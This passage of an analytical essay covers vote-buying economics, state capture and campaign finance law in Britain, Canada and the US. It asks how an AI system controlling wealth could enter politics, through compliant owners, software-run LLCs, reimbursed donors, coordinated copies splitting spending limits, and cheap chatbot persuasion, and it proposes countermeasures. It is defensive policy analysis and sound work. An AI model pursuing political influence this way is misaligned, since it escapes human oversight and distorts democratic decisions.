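Secrecy can be the wrong choice for a legislature, because voters need to know how their representatives voted. But public voting protects a legislature from buyers only if voters notice how members vote. Suppose the three members are legislators, and each would suffer a loss worth 30,000 if constituents saw them vote yes. The buyer's cheapest option is then to compensate two of them for both losses, which costs 2 × (10,000 + 30,000) = 80,000. If constituents barely notice and the loss from being seen is only 1,000, the buyer can go back to paying for decisive votes and win all three members for about 3,000.

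It is unclear how often anyone could use this method. Dal Bó accepts that such complicated offers may be hard to make quickly and safely, and Montesinos paid legislators ordinary monthly sums instead. The near-zero price also disappears if a second buyer is already bidding for the same votes.

### Outbidding a rival

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models a contest between two buyers of legislators' votes. One wants a new law and makes its offers first. The other wants to keep the existing law and can then try to win members back. Suppose a chamber has nine members who don't care about the issue, and the opponent will spend up to 30 million. If the supporter buys five members, the opponent can defeat the law by winning back any one of them, so the supporter has to pay each member 30 million. If the supporter buys seven, the opponent has to win back three, so paying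 each member 10 million is enough.

| Members bought | Members the opponent must win back | Payment to each (million) | Total (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 30 | 150 |
| 6 | 2 | 15 | 90 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 70 |
| 8 | 4 | 7.5 | 60 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 54 |

Buying the whole chamber costs about a third as much as buying a bare majority. But if members disliked the law and each needed an extra 8 million to support it, the cheapest choice would be to buy eight members, because adding a ninth would cost more than it saved. A lopsided vote may therefore be a sign that someone expected competition for the votes, and doesn't prove that members agreed.

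The supporter has to pay at least 54 million to beat an opponent who would spend only 30 million. As Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012) explain in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, the first buyer makes an offer only if it will deter the second. A supporter who values the new law at less than 54 million therefore offers nothing, and the opponent keeps the old law without paying anyone.

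Critics object that nothing in real politics forces one side to bid first. In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, Fehrler and Schneider (2019) tested the model in a laboratory, with people playing the two buyers and fixed rules deciding how the legislators voted. They report that the buyers formed supermajorities and that most of the predicted differences between situations appeared. However, the model poorly predicted how many legislators the buyers would bribe and how much they would pay. It was even less accurate when both sides bid at the same time, though many of its broader predictions held.

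Montesinos also bought two more legislators than he needed for a majority, though he faced no rival buyer of this kind. McMillan and Zoido suggest another reason for the extra votes. If the majority had depended on every defector, any one of them could have threatened to leave and demanded more.

### Second chambers and vetoes

A second chamber raises the price of a new law because the opponent can defeat the law in either chamber. Suppose each chamber has nine members who don't care about the issue. The opponent can use the whole 30 million against whichever majority is weaker, so the supporter has to protect both, at a cost of 54 + 54 = 108 million. If a president can also veto the law, the supporter has to pay the president at least 30 million to prevent the opponent from buying the veto, which brings the total to 138 million.

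Diermeier and Myerson (1999) used a vote-buying model in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*. In the model, a second chamber or a presidential veto can encourage a chamber to create more hurdles of its own, such as committees that can block a bill, because a chamber that is harder to buy can collect more of the payments. A legislature with one chamber and no outside veto has more reason to hand decisions to a leader.

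A second chamber doesn't always make legislators harder to influence. In *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms*, a study of proposals to abolish one chamber in American states, Facchini and Testa (2016) show that when legislators face a strict deadline, having two chambers may weaken their bargaining position against a lobby. In the survey *Bicameralism*, Testa adds that pressure groups may get favourable laws through when neither chamber has time to study the consequences.

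Veto points also make it cheap to stop a law. In the example with two chambers and a president, an opponent willing to spend 30 million can force the law's supporter to spend 138 million. If the supporter can't, the opponent wins without paying anything. Even without a rival buyer, someone who wants to block a bill needs to win over only the cheapest person or group able to stop it. If each chamber favours the bill by five votes to four, that could be a single member of either chamber.

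The same constitution can make it expensive for a company to win a new tax exemption and cheap for another to protect one it already has. Unanimity also makes existing policy hard to change. Dal Bó finds that letting any member impose a unanimity rule would prevent purchases that cost the members more than the buyer gains, but that a real committee would then get very little done.

### Paying every news outlet

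A buyer who wants to hide a scandal has to bribe every news outlet, not just a majority, because one report may be enough to expose it. McMillan and Zoido borrow this argument from a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat. Suppose a government would pay up to 12 million to keep a secret, and an outlet would gain 2 million from a larger audience if it alone revealed the secret. If five outlets all reported the story, they might gain only 400,000 each. But once the government has bribed four of them, the fifth has an exclusive story and can demand 2 million for its silence.

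If each of five outlets can demand 2 million to keep a government's secret, silencing them all costs 10 million. With seven outlets the cost is 14 million, which is more than the secret is worth, and the government gives up. But if one person owns all seven, the government can silence them for perhaps 2 million. The number of independent owners matters more than the number of channels, so Ukraine's Viktor Pinchuk, who owned three channels, would have counted as one seller.

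The argument also assumes that any outlet could do serious damage alone. Montesinos thought only outlets with a mass audience could, and said of the country's leading serious newspaper, "What do I care about El Comercio?" It printed 80,000 copies, while the largest television channel reached 2 million people. Independent newspapers had accused the government of corruption for years without bringing it down, since Montesinos could deny the stories. Channel N, which El Comercio owned, had a small audience but also a film of the bribe. Activists put up large screens in the streets so people without cable could watch.

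### Party discipline and voting systems

In the vote-buying models, members of a legislature decide for themselves how to vote. Where party leaders choose candidates and hand out government posts, most members vote as their leaders ask, so a buyer has little reason to approach them one by one. Suppose a party holds 60 of the 100 seats in a parliament. If its members are independent, a buyer needs 51 votes. If they are strictly disciplined, the buyer needs to win over only the party leader, or a majority of the few people who decide the party's position.

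Party discipline could raise or lower the price of influence. Dal Bó argues that parties can protect legislators by letting them make binding agreements with each other. If the three neighbours could agree to fine anyone who voted yes, the developer could no longer play them off against each other, and they could hold out for nearly everything the sale was worth to the developer. But a party gives this bargaining power to its leaders, so how well it protects legislators depends on those leaders.

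Peru's parties gave almost no protection against bribery. Members of Congress elected for rival parties joined Fujimori's within weeks of the 2000 election, and Montesinos even paid some members of Fujimori's own party $20,000 a month. Fujimori had entered politics without an established party and had to build one.

Legal donations also tend to go to whoever controls the votes. This may be why Britain's two gifts of £36 million went to a party, while American donors often support individual candidates.

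The voting system affects how much power party leaders have. Under a majoritarian system, the candidate with the most votes usually wins a district's only seat. Under a proportional system, parties win seats roughly in line with their share of the vote, often from lists that their leaders draw up. Lists can make it harder for voters to punish a particular politician for taking bribes. But proportional systems make it easier for new parties to win seats, which gives voters more alternatives to a corrupt party.

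Persson, Tabellini and Trebbi (2003) compared about 80 countries and found more corruption where voters choose party lists instead of individuals. Corruption was lower where each district elected more members, though that result was less robust. Kunicová and Rose-Ackerman (2005) found the most corruption in countries with both a powerful president and proportional elections from fixed party lists. These are correlations based mainly on perceived corruption, and the countries also differ in wealth and history.

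The effect can't be large enough to outweigh everything else. In *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann describe a 2004 analysis of a survey of executives in 104 countries. The analysis, which counted some legal forms of influence as state capture, found low levels of it in Scandinavia, where elections are proportional, and much higher levels in the United States, where they are mostly majoritarian.

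### The 1999 survey of firms

The 1999 survey of firms in post-communist countries allows a rough test of these theories. The World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development interviewed managers at nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. They asked managers whether private payments to influence decisions in parliament, the executive, the courts, the central bank or political parties had directly and significantly affected their business. Managers could report such effects without admitting to any payments of their own.

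*Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann 2000) uses the answers to give each country a capture score, the average share of firms affected across these institutions. Azerbaijan had the highest score, 41 per cent. Moldova scored 37, Russia and Ukraine 32, Poland 12, and Hungary and Slovenia 7.

The survey also identified captor firms, which said they made unofficial payments to influence the content of new laws and rules. Captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms in countries with high capture scores, but had hardly any advantage in countries with low scores. But firms as a whole grew about 10 percentage points less over three years in the high-capture countries. Bribes to influence how officials applied existing rules brought firms no clear benefit anywhere.

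The firms that paid to shape the rules, known as captors, were usually newer private firms trying to compete with large firms whose long-standing ties to the state often gave them influence without paying. One thing captors bought was protection for their property. New firms with insecure property rights were almost twice as likely to become captors as those with better protection. In high-capture countries, captors were also more than five times as likely as other firms to say that their property had become more secure.

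Weak courts can increase the demand for political favours. *Intervention, corruption and capture* (Hellman and Schankerman, 2000) reports that nearly 75 per cent of firms in Russia, Ukraine, Moldova and Kyrgyzstan did not trust the state to uphold their property and contract rights, compared with about 25 per cent in Estonia, Hungary and Poland. Azerbaijan is an exception, because it had the highest capture score but only about 25 per cent of its firms lacked this trust.

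Capture was also lower where civil liberties were stronger. Hellman and colleagues estimate that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce a country's capture score by 15 to 30 percentage points. The media model predicts this, since civil liberties include a free press, but they also include freedom to organise and protest, and the survey can't separate their effects. Capture may itself weaken civil liberties if powerful firms help silence critics.

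The highest scores were in countries that had loosened political control without building independent institutions. Dictatorships scored lower, with Uzbekistan at 6 per cent and Belarus at 8. An autocrat who controls parliament and the courts may leave firms little to buy from anyone else, though managers there may also have been afraid to answer honestly.

The survey measured how widespread capture was, but not what each law or official cost, so it can't directly test the prices in the vote-buying models. It does suggest that competition between rich buyers is not enough to protect the law, because rivals can each buy a different favour. Ukraine's rival business groups kept its elections more competitive than Russia's later became, yet the two countries had the same capture score in 1999.

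The firms that gained most also had reason to prevent further change. Hellman and Kaufmann describe governments that freed some prices and sold state companies but were slow to create the institutions that a competitive market needs. Early winners used their influence to keep those institutions from being created. Russia's oil exporters, for example, could keep profiting from controlled domestic prices without any new law, as long as someone blocked the next reform. Hellman and Schankerman found that economic reform was associated with better government in low-capture countries but not in high-capture ones.

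Post-communist countries that changed their governments more often made more progress with market reform, perhaps because bought favours lapsed when ministers lost office.

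## Could wealth controlled by an AI lawfully enter politics?

In Britain, Canada and the United States, money that an AI system controls can lawfully enter politics if the money's legal owner may spend it on politics. The AI system can't donate, because it can't own anything. But election law depends mostly on who owns the money and where the owner is based, and only occasionally on who decides to spend it. An American company that follows an AI system in every decision may give as much to a super PAC as any other American company, while no Canadian company may give to a party.

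### Who owns what an AI controls?

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Humans and many organisations, including companies, are legal persons, but AI systems are not. Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that American law allows only a legal person to act as another's agent. If an AI system buys shares for a firm, the law treats the system as a tool and the purchase as the firm's own.

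The assets therefore belong to someone else. A person may let an AI system manage a fortune and approve whatever it proposes, but the fortune and the decisions are still legally that person's. A company's directors can do the same with the company's assets. In a trust, the trustee owns the assets and must use them as the trust's terms require.

Cryptocurrency is a difficult case because anyone with a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can move the coins. Software can hold a key too, so it might control money whose owner no one can identify. Parties and candidates could lawfully accept little of that money, because all three countries require them to identify anyone who gives more than a small sum.

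A human owner can normally overrule an AI system or switch it off. Company lawyers disagree about whether someone could set up a company with no human owner to do so.

### Companies without human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows software to control a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners are called members, and a private contract, the operating agreement, sets its internal rules. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) describes a founder who sets up an LLC with an operating agreement that commits it to follow a piece of software's decisions. The founder transfers the software to the LLC and then resigns as its only member. The LLC can still own property and sign contracts, but no human has a right to overrule the software from inside the company.

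The software could be simple, but it would need a way to hire a lawyer, or the LLC would lose any lawsuit by default. The state could still regulate or dissolve the LLC.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member had left, because that would defeat the purpose of the LLC statutes. Bayern replies that one-person companies once looked like an abuse of a loophole too, but are now routine. He also describes two arrangements that avoid the objection. In one, two LLCs are each other's only member. In the other, humans remain members, but the operating agreement requires so many consents for any change that they can't realistically take back control. Bayern borrows that idea from research on veto points in legislatures.

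Lauren Scholz has suggested that a contract that simply defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite for a court to enforce. Bayern thinks courts already enforce much vaguer ones. If even one state accepted such companies, others would probably recognise them, because the law of the state where a company is formed normally governs its internal affairs. But Bayern is describing current statutes, and he accepts that legislatures could repeal them.

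LoPucki (2018) accepts much of this legal analysis and is alarmed by it. A company gives software a legal identity, which would let it trade and accumulate wealth while hiding that it is software. *Algorithmic Entities* predicts that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human-controlled companies would be greatest. In a newspaper column that year, LoPucki wrote that legal scholars agreed anyone could lawfully put an algorithm in control of a corporation. Scherer's objections suggest that scholars did not fully agree, at least about companies with no members.

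The dispute may matter less for politics than it seems, because an AI could control wealth without a memberless company. A company with a human director who routinely approves what the software proposes is already lawful almost everywhere, and is far easier to set up. The main difference is that the director can refuse a proposal, and a prosecutor can charge the director if the company breaks the law.

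### State laws against AI personality

Several American states have passed laws to stop AI systems from becoming legal persons. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and in June bills were pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in 12 states and lists Tennessee's as passed, although The Regulatory Review listed it as pending.

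Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming AI for accidents, and other supporters of these laws have cited religious belief or child safety. Campaign money was not the reason for the laws. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that seeks legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers.

Idaho's and Utah's laws stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. If legislators or courts ever recognised AI systems as persons, the systems could accumulate wealth in their own names. The laws help to prevent that within each state, but they do little about the ways AI systems can control wealth now. For example, a company is already a legal person, and it remains one even if its directors follow software's instructions.

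Ohio's House Bill 469 would prevent an AI system from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). That might rule out an operating agreement that formally puts software in charge of a company, though a human manager could presumably still follow the software's advice.

### Which owners may donate?

The same AI-held fortune could do very different things in each country, depending on who owned it.

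| Legal owner | Canada (Canadian dollars) | Britain | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen living there | $1,775 a year to each party | Any amount to a party, if on the electoral register | $7,000 to a candidate; any amount to a super PAC |
| A domestic company | Nothing to a party; any amount to a third party | Any amount to a party, if it does business there | Nothing to a candidate; any amount to a super PAC |
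| A foreign company | Nothing | Nothing to a party | Nothing |

Canada has the strictest rules on donations to parties. Only citizens and permanent residents may donate, and AI systems and companies are neither. AI-held wealth can therefore reach a Canadian party only as small donations from eligible people's own money. It can reach third parties more easily, because they may accept money from companies.

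Britain's test for company donors does not cover how a company makes its decisions. Company law, however, requires every British company to have at least one human director, and directors have a duty to use their own judgement. A company also generally needs its shareholders' approval to give more than £5,000 a year to politics, though a sole shareholder could approve the gift alone. A director who approved everything an AI proposed would breach a duty to the company but not election law, and the gift would still come from a permissible donor. The 2026 bill would add tests of British ownership and profit. A company with no human owners would presumably fail them, but a profitable company with a British owner would pass.

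The United States bans political spending by foreign nationals, including companies formed or based abroad. It also bars foreign nationals from taking part in an American company's decisions about election spending, a rare rule about who decides rather than who owns. If engineers in another country told a company's software which candidates to support, the company would probably be breaking the law. But an AI system has no nationality, so if the software chose the candidates by itself, it would be hard to show that any foreign national had taken part. The ban therefore barely restricts AI-held wealth in American companies that earn their money at home.

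### Hawaii and Montana take away a power

In 2026 two American states adopted laws that would stop nearly all companies, whoever controls them, from spending on elections. Neither law was aimed at AI. Both rest on the idea that a company has only the powers state law gives it, so a state can decline to give companies the power to spend on elections.

On 14 May 2026, Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, signed Act 11, which is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. It covers companies, partnerships, unions and non-profits, including those from other states that do business in Hawaii, and exempts news and commentary. An organisation that breaks this law can lose its permission to operate, or the state can dissolve it. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Lines Drawn On Citizens United Might Surprise You* (2026) reports that legislators passed the bill in a hurry and expected to fix its problems in 2027.

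Montana's voters approved a similar measure, Initiative 194, by 65 per cent to 34 on 3 November 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to artificial persons, which the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* defines as entities that owe their existence, legal status or limited liability to state law. An entity from outside Montana that spends money on a vote there automatically counts as doing business in the state, so the rule applies to it too. Any entity that breaks the rule loses limited liability and the other privileges that Montana gives it. To get them back, it must surrender an amount equal to what it spent and promise to comply in future.

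Initiative 194 would void any clause in an operating agreement that grants the power to spend on elections, so the agreement that puts software in charge of Bayern's hypothetical company could not give the software that power. Political committees, including super PACs, could still campaign in Montana, but only with money from individuals.

Neither law restricts political spending by individuals. In Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii’s New Law on Corporate Donations Is a Model for US States* (2026), three supporters of Hawaii's law, including a former chief justice of the state, accept that wealthy people will still be able to spend without limit. A billionaire who gives personal money on an AI system's advice would face no new limits.

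### Can a state withhold the power to spend?

Tom Moore, a lawyer at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, devised the legal theory behind both laws. Moore argues in *Transparent Election Initiative* that the company in *Citizens United* already had the power to spend on elections, and that the Court held the government could not restrict its right to use that power. On this view, no case requires a state to grant the power in the first place. Moore cites two centuries of decisions that let states define, change or revoke companies' powers, starting with *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* in 1819.

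History supports Moore's argument. Until the early twentieth century, states routinely limited what companies could do. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* (2026) that no one thought those limits were impermissible. States loosened them to compete for business, not because courts required it.

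Opponents reply that if the First Amendment forbids a state to ban something, the state can't get the same result by withholding the power to do it. The constitutional scholar Ilya Shapiro relies on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which the government generally may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. Here the benefit is being able to form a company, and the right is free speech. Floyd Abrams, who helped win *Citizens United*, considers the Montana measure an attempt to get round that ruling. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii's *Act 11* adds that by exempting the press, the state chooses which companies may speak.

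Moore answers that no one loses the right to speak, because a company's owners can still spend their own money on elections, just not through an entity that the state created for business. The law professor Daniel Greenwood told Bloomberg Government that the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions is fairly incoherent when applied to companies, so the outcome is hard to predict.

Moore's theory sets no clear limit on the powers a state may withhold from companies. If withholding a power never restricts speech, a state could also refuse companies the power to publish criticism of its governor. Courts would surely reject that, and they would then need a reason to treat election spending differently. The theory also resembles Justice William Rehnquist's dissent in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), which likewise started from the state's role in creating companies. The present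 Supreme Court would have to disturb either its political speech decisions or some old principles of company law, and its recent record suggests that it would protect the speech decisions.

Political spending by a company with no human members might be easier to restrict. *Citizens United* relied partly on the idea that companies are associations of citizens, who don't lose their rights by acting together, and this reasoning doesn't apply to a company with no citizens in it. But the Court also stressed the public's interest in hearing speech from any source, which would favour even a company run entirely by software. Bayern's argument doesn't settle the matter because it concerns only basic capacities such as owning property, not constitutional rights.

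The Grassroot Institute, a free-market think tank, sued over Hawaii's law in June, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued in September. One judge has both cases and, as of 13 November, had not decided whether to block the law while they continue (Wing, 2026, *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*). Hawaii's attorney general had warned legislators that the bill would probably be impossible to defend.

Conservative groups and the state Republican Party sued over the Montana Plan on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The party complained that it would lose corporate money it uses for independent spending, according to The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). Montana's attorney general will not defend the measure (Ambarian, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*, 2026). The group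 that proposed it has asked to defend it instead (O'Brien, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*, 2026).

### Finding out who really decides

Where companies may donate, voters and regulators often want to know a company's beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it, even if other companies or trusts stand in between. Britain has kept a public register of beneficial owners since 2016. It covers anyone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes, and anyone who otherwise has significant influence or control. The United States passed a law in 2021 that would have required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

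These registers rest on the assumption that a human is in control. If one person owns a company and always follows an AI system's advice, the register will correctly name that person but not mention the AI. If no human owns or controls the company, under international standards the company should name a senior manager instead, who may only be carrying out the software's decisions. An entry that names no real owner is still a useful warning that someone should look more closely.

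All three countries ban political donations made in another person's name, because otherwise contribution limits and disclosure rules would have little effect. If a company's software reimbursed employees for donations, the company would be breaking the law just as SNC-Lavalin did in Canada, even if the plan originated with the software. But if an AI system persuaded many people to give their own money to a party, those people would be the true donors, because the bans depend on whose money is given, not on where the advice came from.

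A case between these two would be harder. Suppose a person legally owns a fortune but has promised to use it as an AI system directs. A donation from that fortune might not count as one made in someone else's name, because the owner would be giving their own money, even though they had decided nothing. Before the law could treat the AI system as the real donor, it would have to recognise the system as someone who could donate. Investigators would also have to prove that the promise existed. Severe penalties usually require proof that someone knowingly broke the rules, and a person who approves hundreds of payments without reading them may not have known what any of them was for.

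*How to Count AIs*, a 2026 article by the law professor Yonathan Arbel and co-authors, calls for a way to tie every action by an AI system to a human, so that the law can hold people responsible for the systems they make and use. It also calls for a way to tell AI systems apart, because humans can't always control them perfectly and the law may sometimes have to govern the systems' behaviour directly.

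Arbel and co-authors propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Each A-corp would hold the computing power and other resources its AI systems need, so the systems would have reason to share control only with others that have the same goals. If this worked, regulators would know which company was responsible for a payment and which humans owned that company. But the A-corp would give AI-held wealth a recognised legal owner. Under current rules, an A-corp registered and doing business in Britain could become a permissible donor, and an American A-corp could give to a super PAC, unless legislators barred A-corps from politics when creating this kind of company.

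## Which institutions would do most against AI-held wealth?

The evidence on political money comes from human donors and their companies and unions, so any ranking of institutions against AI-held wealth is an inference. A year-round spending limit on parties and campaign groups, combined with independent courts that can freeze assets quickly, would probably protect best. Donation limits would help less if an AI system could find many people willing to donate. Monetary limits do little to restrain persuasion and lobbying that cost almost nothing.

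### How an AI holder of wealth might differ

An AI system can't vote, but this hardly limits its political influence, since even a billionaire's influence owes little to their single vote. It also can't stand for office, though a person can stand on its behalf. Few voters have supported such candidates so far. *Synthetic political actors* describes a mayoral candidate who served as legal proxy for a chatbot called VIC and won 327 votes. Another candidacy, AI Steve, finished last of eight with 179 votes.

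An AI system's ability to copy itself matters more. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein point out that replicating an AI system is as easy as copying and pasting. A rich person who wants a thousand lobbyists, lawyers and organisers has to find and pay them. An AI system could use copies of itself to do much of that work, paying only for the computing, and save its money for things its own work can't provide.

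An AI system also can't go to prison. Salib and Goldstein add that if an AI system already expects humans to switch it off, it has little more to lose by breaking the law. Its human helpers can still go to prison, so legal penalties would work mainly by deterring them.

These differences matter only if the AI system pursues political goals, either because its owner wants it to or because it has developed goals of its own.

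### Limits on donations and on spending

Rules on who may donate would stop a foreign company run by software from donating, but not a citizen who approves whatever an AI system proposes. Britain's planned ban on crypto donations would block the most direct way for software that controls a crypto wallet to fund a party. The clause, as printed in Hansard, covers sponsorship, membership fees and payment of a party's expenses as well as gifts.

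A contribution limit weakens as willing donors multiply. If *n* people each give the maximum *c*, and the party may spend no more than *S*, the most it can spend is the smaller of *n* × *c* and *S*. With Canada's limits, in Canadian dollars, that gives:

| People giving the maximum | Contribution limit only | With a $36 million spending limit as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,775 | $1,775 |
| 1,000 | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
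| 20,000 | $35.5 million | $35.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | $1.8 billion | $36 million |

An AI system could recruit donors by illegally repaying them or by lawfully persuading them to give their own money. Repayment becomes riskier as the number of donors grows. If each donor independently has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting the scheme, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 100 donors all keep quiet, but almost no chance that 20,000 do. Lawful persuasion doesn't carry this risk, so the contribution limit constrains it much less.

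The spending limit applies no matter how many donors there are or who they are. One of its two weaknesses is that it applies only for a set period. UK Parliament's *Political donations and campaign finance regulation*, a motion signed by 33 British MPs, calls for a cap on donations and a limit on party spending outside general elections.

The other weakness is that each new group may get its own limit. A British third party may spend about £762,000 in the year before an election, so 100 of them could spend £76 million, more than twice the limit for a party. Running 100 groups takes a lot of human work, but AI agents could do most of the paperwork. Canada forbids such splitting, and British third parties that campaign under a common plan have to count their spending on it together. Investigators usually prove a common plan by finding messages or meetings, but copies of one AI system might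 make the same choices without communicating. A better rule would add up the spending of all groups under the same control, including control by the same AI system.

### How persuasive is AI?

Conversations with AI can change political opinions, at least among people who agree to have them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. After about nine minutes, the leading models had moved participants' opinions roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, relative to those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained.

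Money may not buy much of an advantage in AI persuasion. Training a small, freely available model for persuasion raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the effect of a far larger commercial model. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Opinions about candidates seem harder to move. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* summarises an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, published in *Nature* in December 2025. About six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them,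 as Nature Asia notes, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

Newer models have done better against human campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent difference between chatbots and campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with later models and found that a conversation raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video.

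AI models were also more persuasive than expert debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

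Speed and volume seem to explain the AI's lead over the debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A limit on how fast or how much a political chatbot may write could therefore reduce the AI's lead in a way that a spending limit can't, though it would be hard to enforce.

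In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking with AI made 14,779 British adults more likely to sign real petitions. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause, and the models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

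That last result matters for contribution limits, because an AI system looking for donors has to find sympathisers and get them to give. In the study with the debaters, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children. But the sums in such experiments are small. In the first petition study, people gave an average of 8p more to the organisation behind the petition, from a bonus the researchers had paid them. Getting 20,000 Canadians to give $1,775 each would be much harder.

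### What persuasion costs

The experiments paid people to take part, whereas a campaign has to get their attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried this in 2025 with advertisements on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, each of which used about $0.05 of computing. If a conversation lastingly persuades one person in 20, as their survey experiments suggested, the cost is:

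($199.74 ÷ 55) + $0.05 ≈ $3.68 a conversation

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74 a persuaded voter

Other ways of recruiting people cut the cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot to as little as $48, compared with an estimated $100 for ordinary video advertising. But the comparison favours chatbots, because it assumes that they keep all of their effect outside the laboratory and that advertisements keep only 1 per cent, the lowest of 12 experts' estimates. If advertisements kept 14 per cent, the median estimate, they would cost only about $7 per voter persuaded.

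Reaching enough people is the bigger obstacle. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes. At the prices in their test, this would cost only about $4 million, so a much larger fund couldn't simply buy more of the same. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that the number of people a message reaches deserves more attention than its effect on each of them.

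Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could try to influence its users without paying for advertising, and an outsider might struggle to tell a campaign from ordinary answers.

Spending limits work badly in these cases. The British limit for third parties is roughly $1 million, which would pay for about 270,000 conversations at $3.68 each. If the people were already there and the only cost was computing, at $0.05 per conversation, it would pay for 20 million. British law also excludes volunteers' unpaid time from campaign spending. If regulators treated an AI agent's work the same way, even the computing cost would not count toward the limit.

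Lobbying has a similar problem. American agencies must invite public comments before adopting most regulations, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) reports that AI-generated comments are already flooding the process. Agencies could soon be unable to tell real public opinion from manufactured opinion. Detecting AI-written text might help them weigh comments appropriately, but the techniques are still immature. Meetings with ministers are harder to multiply because ministers' time is limited. Publishing their diaries and limiting access to ministers would therefore remain more effective than limiting lobbying budgets.

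### Disclosure, media and veto points

Disclosure can embarrass a politician who benefits from an AI system's money, as happened to Darline Graham in South Carolina, even though it can't shame the AI system itself. To have this effect, the disclosure would have to show that an AI system decides how the money is used, which a register of owners doesn't do.

News outlets also have to report what the records show. Montesinos paid Peru's television channels a little over $3 million a month, and $10 billion would cover those payments for more than 250 years. A fund of that size could outbid almost anyone for a news outlet. A country would therefore need to limit how many outlets one owner may control, and to have some outlets that can't be sold, such as a public broadcaster with secure funding.

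Veto points would still make a new law expensive to buy. AI might lower the price somewhat, because software could quickly work out the complicated offers in Dal Bó's method of bribing a committee.

Veto points also protect existing rules, so legislatures would do much better to restrict the political use of AI-held wealth before it builds up. Once it has, its controller could stop new restrictions by winning over a single group with veto power.

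### Courts that can freeze assets

Freezing assets works even on someone who doesn't fear punishment, because it takes away the means to act. A fine is much weaker. The British Electoral Commission's planned maximum fine of £500,000 would be less than 0.01 per cent of a $10 billion fund.

A court can freeze bank accounts, shares and land through orders to banks, companies and registries. If only an AI has the private key to its cryptocurrency, a court can't freeze the coins this way, but it can order exchanges not to convert them into ordinary money. An AI can also move money in seconds, so courts would need to be able to freeze assets first and hold a hearing soon afterwards.

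Governments can abuse that power, as the cases of Yukos and Poroshenko show. A government could accuse any rich opponent of following an AI system's orders, so an independent judge should have to approve the freeze and review it quickly.

### A $10 billion fund in four systems

Suppose an AI system directs a $10 billion fund. The fund's legal owner is a citizen living in the country, who approves everything the system proposes.

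| System | Most the owner may give a party or candidate | Most the owner may spend on an independent campaign |
|---|---|---|
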